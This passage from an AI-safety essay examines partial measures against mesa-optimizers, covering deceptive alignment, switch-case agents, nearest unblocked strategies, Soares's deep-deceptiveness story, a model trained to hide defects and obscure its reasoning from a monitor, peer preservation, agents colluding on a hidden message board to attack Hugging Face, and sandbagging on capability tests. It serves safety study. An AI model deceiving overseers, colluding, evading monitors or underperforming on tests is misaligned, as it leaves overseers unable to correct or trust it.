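Suppose the developers train the recommender in a simulator where users' tastes never change. One network might maximize the clicks it would get if tastes stayed fixed, while another maximizes the clicks it actually gets. These are equal in the simulator, so both networks would show gardening posts in both weeks, and training could not tell them apart. After deployment, when tastes can change, the second network would switch to outrage. The base optimizer had no chance to reject this network because the simulator contained no incentive to manipulate users.

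The developers could instead train on real users and apply the path-specific score. Manipulation would then earn 60 points while gardening earned 80, so training would select against a network that openly pursued actual clicks. This is an advantage of managing incentives, but it works only if the network shows its goal during training. A deceptively aligned network could choose gardening until training ended.

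Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar ambiguity in reinforcement learning. An AI system might want a high reward in the current episode, strong reinforcement for each action, or to be deployed. Any of these could lead to good behaviour in training, but each would give the system different reasons to influence the world afterwards.

The same gap explains why Krueger worried that a system with a good model of the world might try to control it. If a predictor's mesa-objective is to match a fixed set of data, it gains nothing by controlling the world. But if its mesa-objective is to make accurate predictions in general, it would benefit from making people more predictable. Both goals lead to the same answers on a fixed dataset, and a predictor could behave differently under the second only if it understood how to influence people.

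### Can training hit a bad optimizer by chance?

Maxwell's main doubt about managing incentives was that training is partly random and may find a planner with the wrong goal by accident.

The Q-learning results support part of this. With the same algorithm and rewards, the agent ignored the long-term incentive in two runs and followed it in the other three. This shows that an objective doesn't fully determine behaviour. But the agents were too simple to contain a mesa-optimizer, so the results don't show how often training produces a planner with the wrong goal.

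Bengio disagrees with Maxwell about the odds. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on Scientist AI, he argues that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper develops this into a bound:

*chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting possible Predictors into groups with similar training error. For each group, they consider what share would be dangerous if Predictors were drawn at random, as they are before training. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply it. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

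They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones, to get past the guardrail. If a harmful plan needs 100 wrong answers and each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that all 100 occur is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training gives no direct reward for harmful effects.

A mesa-optimizer weakens the intuition behind this argument, because a single goal inside a network could produce all 100 errors. If training creates such a goal once in a thousand runs, the chance of the coordinated errors is roughly one in a thousand, however unlikely they would be as separate accidents. The bound allows for this, since C includes any tendency of training to favour dangerous Predictors. But a large enough C makes the bound useless, and nobody has measured C or R for a real network. Hubinger argues that training favours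 compact solutions, which is one reason to think that search, at least, could be much more common in trained networks than in random ones.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous mesa-optimizer would have to reveal its plans in the Predictor's written explanations or keep making coordinated errors, which would tend to raise its training error. They acknowledge that some internal beliefs might never appear in words, and that an optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Experiments on a small version of Scientist AI with deliberately planted goals could help show whether steering those few answers would raise the training error enough for gradient descent to remove the optimizer.

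### Optimizers inside optimizers

Maxwell also suggested that an aligned mesa-optimizer could develop another optimizer inside itself, with a different goal. To do this, the mesa-optimizer would have to search over algorithms or build something that learns. The internal planners found so far couldn't produce a new optimizer, because Leela searches over chess moves and the Sokoban agents search over routes for boxes.

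The possibility is more realistic for an AI system that trains other models, as leading AI companies hope their systems will do. The system would face the same inner alignment problem as the original engineers. If it was aligned, it would have a reason to prevent a misaligned successor, but it would still need to know how. A causal diagram of its own training would not show the incentives in the training it ran for the next model.

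### Optimizers that arise from prediction

Maxwell also objected that he saw no easy way to control the incentives of a mesa-optimizer that develops during supervised or unsupervised learning, where a model learns from examples instead of rewards for its actions.

Krueger's approach seems to need no extra work when a language model learns from a fixed collection of text. The model's predictions don't affect the text, so the diagram has no path through which control could improve the score. But developers have no obvious way to go further. If the training score depends only on predicting the next word, mesa-optimizers that predict the text equally well get the same score, even if they have different plans for the world beyond the text.

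*AI Safety* suggests that language models may acquire human drives by predicting human writing, and that this could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with any task the user has set. One example is peer preservation, in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. If this explanation is right, removing control incentives from the objective would not be enough, because the drives would come from the data.

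Scientist AI addresses this possibility by recording human goals as facts about the people who hold them. This makes it the most direct response to Maxwell's objection, but no experiment has tested its central assumption. As a preliminary test, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on the converted data with the new objective, then comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. The complete design would train a model from scratch, since a pretrained one might already have the drives the design is meant to avoid.

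### Competence before values

Maxwell also feared that training might produce a competent planner before it instilled the right values. This objection has some force because developers usually teach a language model to predict a huge amount of text before they shape its behaviour as an assistant. A method that removes control incentives only in the second stage would, like MONA, act on a network that was already capable. To avoid this, developers would have to manage incentives from the start, as Scientist AI is designed to do.

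Bengio and colleagues intend their bound to hold at every step of training, so it covers the intermediate networks that worried Maxwell. It still requires C to stay small throughout training, including while the Predictor is getting good at modelling people and plans. A Predictor that learns from fixed data has few ways to do harm before deployment, unless it can exploit the computers that run it. An agent that learns by acting in the real world could do harm much earlier. If the causal diagram omitted one path, such an agent could have both the ability to do harm and a reason to do it.

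## What risk remains after partial suppression?

If a causal diagram is missing a path, a developer might close that gap by drawing a better diagram. Other gaps remain whichever partial measure the developer picks. A network can do harm without searching, blocked behaviour can return in another form, planning can move into the system around the network, and small risks can add up over many uses.

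### Harm without search

Weakening search does nothing to prevent harm from a network that never searches. Barnett (2020) describes such a network, the switch-case agent, in *Malign generalization without internal search*. It works out which of several situations it is in, carries out a fixed routine for that situation, and starts again, without ever comparing options.

His example is a program that lands a spacecraft on the moon. A pair of flags marks each landing pad, but every pad in training also happens to be red. The program could learn three rules. If the red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps those settings, and if the red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35%. These rules work throughout training. If there is later a blue pad and a red crater, the same rules will steer the craft just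 as skilfully into the crater.

The program fails in the same way as the maze-solver that navigates expertly to the green arrow instead of the exit. Learning more about the moon wouldn't fix this, because the program already locates the red ground correctly. Limiting lookahead or computation wouldn't help either, since the program doesn't look ahead and its three rules take almost no computation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines this kind of failure without the 2019 framework's assumptions about what happens inside a network, and warns that coherent behaviour toward an unintended goal could be catastrophic in more powerful systems.

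A program with three rules poses little threat, but Barnett argues that the same structure could become very capable if its routines did more, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. Some of these routines could themselves be powerful searches. Suppose a travel program learns to plan a route to Paris for anyone with a red ticket, because every passenger with a red ticket in training was going there. When a passenger with a red ticket wants to go to Rome, the program finds the fastest route to Paris. The search works perfectly, but the rule that triggered it is wrong. Weakening the search would make the route slower without correcting the destination.

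Hubinger replied that this is still mesa-optimization, with an objective that depends on the situation. He also thought, though he was quite unsure, that a system can't become capable enough across varied conditions to pose a serious risk without optimization. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked as well. Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics.

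The disagreement between Barnett and Hubinger affects which inspection tools developers should build. Barnett expected that a tool that looks for a search and its objective would miss a switch-case agent, which follows fixed rules. Hubinger thought such rules would be fairly easy to read. He worried more about systems whose own optimization keeps changing their objectives, as seems to happen with people's goals.

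The 2019 definition also leaves out control processes, as Demski pointed out in *Selection vs Control*. His example is a guided missile that steers by a formula. If the target is crossing at 200 metres per second and the missile needs 10 seconds to reach it, the missile multiplies the two numbers and aims 2,000 metres ahead. Demski added in an online discussion that such a controller uses no processing power for internal search, so a limit on computation that eliminated mesa-optimizers could leave the controller in place.

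The other participant in Demski's discussion doubted that a formula would be enough for harder tasks, such as choosing a good target in an area and evading countermeasures on the way. Demski thought, with low confidence, that a controller without internal selection is more likely to behave incoherently in unfamiliar situations. That would usually make it less dangerous than a system that pursues the wrong goal well.

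Complete prevention, strictly defined as removing all explicit search, has the same weakness, because it would not change either the moon lander or the missile. Varying the colour of the pads in training would help the lander more than any limit on search.

### Getting around a block

If engineers forbid the plan a system ranks highest, it will move on to the next one, which may be almost the same. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this problem. Suppose a system has to make people happy, and its highest-scoring plan is to give everyone heroin, for 100 points. A similar drug scores 99, another scores 98, and the best plan the engineers would accept scores 60. If they ban heroin, the system loses only one point by giving people the next drug instead. To get the acceptable plan, the engineers have to ban every bad plan that scores above 60, and they are unlikely to think of them all.

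The problem arises only under three conditions. First, the system has to be searching for something, so that it looks for another route when one is blocked. Second, the domain has to contain too many alternatives for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, engineers who ban the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent. Third, the system must lack a full grasp of what its makers value, since otherwise they could just tell it to avoid anything bad.

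A similar problem arose at a naval wargame tournament in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet that exploited the rules on fuel ships, so the organizers changed the rules. By Lenat's account, quoted in a comment on Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole let a fleet stay agile by having damaged ships sink themselves.

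Maxwell acknowledged that stunting faces this problem, because blocking one kind of lookahead leaves others. He thought it was relatively tractable in this case because different kinds of lookahead often improve the same predictions, so blocking updates toward those predictions should remove the reward for all of them. In stunting, gradient descent is the search that may find a way around the block, since it keeps any permitted change that improves the score, and it doesn't get weaker when the network's own search does.

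Armstrong suggested having a system learn what a set of prohibitions has in common. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. It would infer that it shouldn't break vases, instead of following a separate rule for each colour. Armstrong hoped that systems could extend this to prohibitions very different from their examples. He left open whether this would work, and whether a system might instead learn to manipulate the people setting the rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends approving a set of strategies in advance rather than banning bad ones as they appear.

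Weakening a system's search also helps, because the system has to find a way around a block before it can use it. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 gets around a certain block and that the system considers plans at random. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a way around |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

A block that usually fails against a search of 10,000 plans usually holds if the search is cut to 100. A skilled planner would need fewer attempts to get past the block, because it would start with plans similar to the blocked one.

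### Reassembling a forbidden thought

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that training a system not to think deceptive thoughts may not prevent deception, even if the training works as intended. He called this deep deceptiveness and illustrated it with a story he admits is fanciful.

In the story, an AI system sends experiments to a biology lab. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down anything resembling a deceptive thought. Human operators review long instructions, which causes delays. The system can't think about avoiding review, but it can notice the delays and treat them as an obstacle. When its thoughts about the delays keep stalling, it translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, a method that has worked elsewhere, and searches for a solution there. It finds a way to time its requests that gets them past the operators more easily. The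 mechanisms against deception don't react, because training never required them to detect deception in this form.

Soares argues that deceptiveness is not a property of individual thoughts. The steps that lead a system to deceive its operators are also useful for other purposes. The same abstract method can help with strategy games or network routing, so training the system never to use it would make the system much less capable. If deceiving the operators would help the system reach its goals, a system that keeps getting better at noticing useful facts will probably find a way to exploit that. He therefore thinks that preventing deception in a less capable system would be weak evidence about a more capable one. The system could also get around its restrictions by building another AI that lacks them.

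Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, asked why the system would find such an elaborate route before a more mundane one. Soares agreed the question was fair. Xu also thought that most people who want to train honest AI systems would train them to report their thinking faithfully, not just punish deceptive behaviour. Soares expected such shallow training to have much the same problem, because a system can understand its own thinking without caring about reporting it.

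In another discussion of the story, participants considered whether an aversion to deception could withstand the system's other goals. One saw no reason why it couldn't, since the aversion and the goals interfere with each other and the outcome should depend on factors such as which is stronger or which developed first. Another replied that deception is much harder to define than an engineering goal, so training might produce only a set of reflexes against it, and these might not survive once the system started examining its own thinking. Someone else pointed out that poetry is also hard to define, yet language models learn to write it. The reply was that a slightly wrong idea of deception could do a lot of harm, whereas a slightly wrong idea of poetry is harmless.

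*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* argues that a model with the goal of not deceiving people would do better. The system in the story could have worked out that its plan would mislead the operators, but it had no reason to check. A system with the goal of not deceiving people would use its abilities to do so. This may well be right, but developers would have to give the system the correct goal, and partial suppression is supposed to reduce risk when they can't be sure they have done that.

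Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build a system whose goals really would not benefit from deception, which resembles Krueger's hope of managing incentives. Or they could understand the system's thinking well enough to notice when harmless thoughts combine into a deceptive one. He thinks this would take far more understanding than people who propose simply penalizing deception seem to expect.

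His argument is a bigger problem for measures that block one kind of reasoning, such as planning about operators, than for measures that limit reasoning in general. The system in his story runs several lines of thought, monitors them, translates a problem into a new form and searches for a solution by brute force. A tight limit on computation might stop this process partway, though it would probably make the system worse at biology too.

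Experiments have produced simpler cases of hidden behaviour, such as the agent in Cloud and colleagues' grid that avoided ghosts only under oversight. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model trained to conceal product defects. After learning from documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and that it might be shut down, the model kept denying the defects but made its reasoning less revealing. The monitor caught only about 40% of its deceptive answers.

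Further training then made the model more honest about defects and its remaining deception easier to detect, so hidden behaviour is not always permanent. But the researchers had created the behaviour and knew what to look for. Developers who don't know what a model is hiding would find it much harder to tell whether such training had worked.

### Planning outside the network

Even if developers limit planning inside a network, the system around it may still plan. Maxwell conceded this about his own proposals, but argued that an external search would be easier to understand because engineers would know what it was looking for. For instance, a search for the most plausible text would be very unlikely to look for weaknesses in the computers running it.

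AI agents in 2026 don't fit this picture very well. They write plans in text, act through software tools and read the results. The same model proposes and judges the plans, using standards it learned in training. Much of the planning now happens outside the network, where people can read it, but engineers still haven't directly specified its objective.

Developers also have a strong reason to allow this kind of planning, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series get better results when they use a lot of extra computation to work through problems in text.

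Limiting each model separately doesn't limit what a group of them can do. Suppose no model can plan more than ten steps. One model could divide a task into ten parts and pass them to ten others, each of which could do the same. The resulting 100 models could plan ten steps each, or 1,000 in total. A group can even go wrong without any member planning. A commenter on Barnett's post mentioned the "death spirals" of ants, which can arise from ants following simple patterns of behaviour, whether or not any individual ant searches.

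In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators could read the agents' reasoning afterwards, but they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages.

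This partly supports Maxwell. Reconstructing the same plans from the networks' internal values would have been far harder with existing tools. But the investigators were reading about an attack that had already happened, and they had more text than they could read themselves.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues discussed a possible future in which many specialized AI services build and run other services, with people supervising at various layers. A mesa-optimizer could arise in a service that performs a final task, or in one that creates other services and so influences everything below it.

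Operators can restrict external planning without retraining the model by limiting the number of agents, closing communication channels, restricting tools and requiring approval for certain actions. They have no comparable way to restrict a plan inside a network. The external controls can fail, though, as the isolation that OpenAI intended for its agents did.

### Small risks over many runs

Even a very effective measure may leave too much risk if people use a system often enough. If each run has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in *n* runs is:

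*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The following figures illustrate this and are not estimates for any real system:

| Chance of harm per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

If each run is made ten times safer, a developer can do about ten times as many runs for the same total risk. If use of the system grows tenfold in a year, that year's growth cancels the improvement. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 runs, a developer would need to reduce the risk per run to about one in a million.

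Whether runs are independent depends on the kind of failure. An agent that occasionally misreads an instruction can make that mistake separately in each run. But copies of a deceptively aligned model all have the same weights. If training has a 1% chance of producing such a model, the chance is still 1% when developers release 100 copies, but if it happens, all 100 have the wrong goal. If developers instead trained 100 models independently, each with a 1% chance, the chance of producing at least one deceptively aligned model would be about 63%.

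Developers can combine several measures so that one catches what another misses, a strategy known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which compares seven alignment techniques across seven ways they can fail, points out that how well this works depends on how much the failures overlap. Suppose three measures each stop 90% of dangerous plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the first measure misses 100. If the failures are independent, the second misses 10 of these and the third misses one, so only 0.1% of the original risk remains. If all three miss the same 100 plans, the second and third measures add nothing and 10% of the risk remains.

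Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans get past all three measures for the same reason. Each measure also misses 90 of the other 990, or one in 11, and these failures are independent. The number of plans that get through is then:

*10 + 990/11³ ≈ 10.7*

The overlap affects only 1% of the plans, but it makes the remaining risk almost 11 times what it would be if all the failures were independent.

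Some of the measures considered so far probably share weaknesses. MONA and path-specific objectives both change what training rewards, so a deceptively aligned model that cooperates during training could get past both. A lookahead limit and a cap on hidden computation could both miss a harmful plan that takes only one or two steps. Combining a cap on hidden computation with filtered training data looks better, because someone who supplies the missing facts in a prompt doesn't also give the model more layers to reason with.

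It is also more reasonable to assume that safety measures fail independently when the failures are accidental than when a system is deliberately evading them. If one plan in 1,000 gets past every measure, a system that makes mistakes at random will rarely produce it, but a capable planner may search for it. Weakening the planner can therefore make the other measures more reliable, even if weakening it would not be safe enough by itself.

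### Holding up to a stated level

The calculation for repeated runs assumes that nobody responds to a failure. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous attempt in 1% of runs, but is weak enough for operators to stop 90% of its attempts. The chance of disaster is then 0.1% per run. If the operators never fix the problem, disaster is almost certain over 10,000 runs. If they shut the agent down after the first attempt they catch, and fix the problem before running it again, the chance of disaster from this cause is at most 10%. A stronger agent that evades the operators 90% of the time would probably succeed before they had any warning.

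This is a good reason to prefer a weak mesa-optimizer to a strong one, but the operators have to notice the warning and respond properly. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last. METR mentions earlier incidents during training, so the attack wasn't the first warning.

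Weaker optimization may also make a wrong objective less harmful. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a trained network that isn't an optimizer might not pursue a flawed objective to the extremes at which the results become bad. Developers might then be able to tolerate some errors in the training objective. A weak optimizer could offer some of the same benefit, but the example of the short-sighted agent that strips its environment shows that weaker optimizers are not always safer.

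Partial measures can also give researchers more time to work on inner alignment or better ways of reading networks. If the time horizon of Anthropic's leading models without written reasoning kept doubling every nine months, a measure that cut it to a quarter would set it back by 18 months. But progress can be much faster. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the estimated horizon probably grew between 5 and 13 times, which would more than cancel a fourfold reduction.

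A partial measure can be worth using even if it eventually fails, as Krueger expected incentive management to do. Developers could state the highest capability level at which they expect a measure to work, test each new model against that level, and strengthen the measure or stop before a model exceeds it. In the earlier example, a 14-step limit on lookahead stopped being safe once the agent could gain control in 4 steps instead of 10. Developers would have to discover that improvement in testing and tighten the limit before releasing the new version.

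This works only if the tests measure the model's real ability. GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in OpenAI's adversarial tests. A model that did this might appear to need 10 steps when it needed only 4, and the developers would leave the limit at 14.
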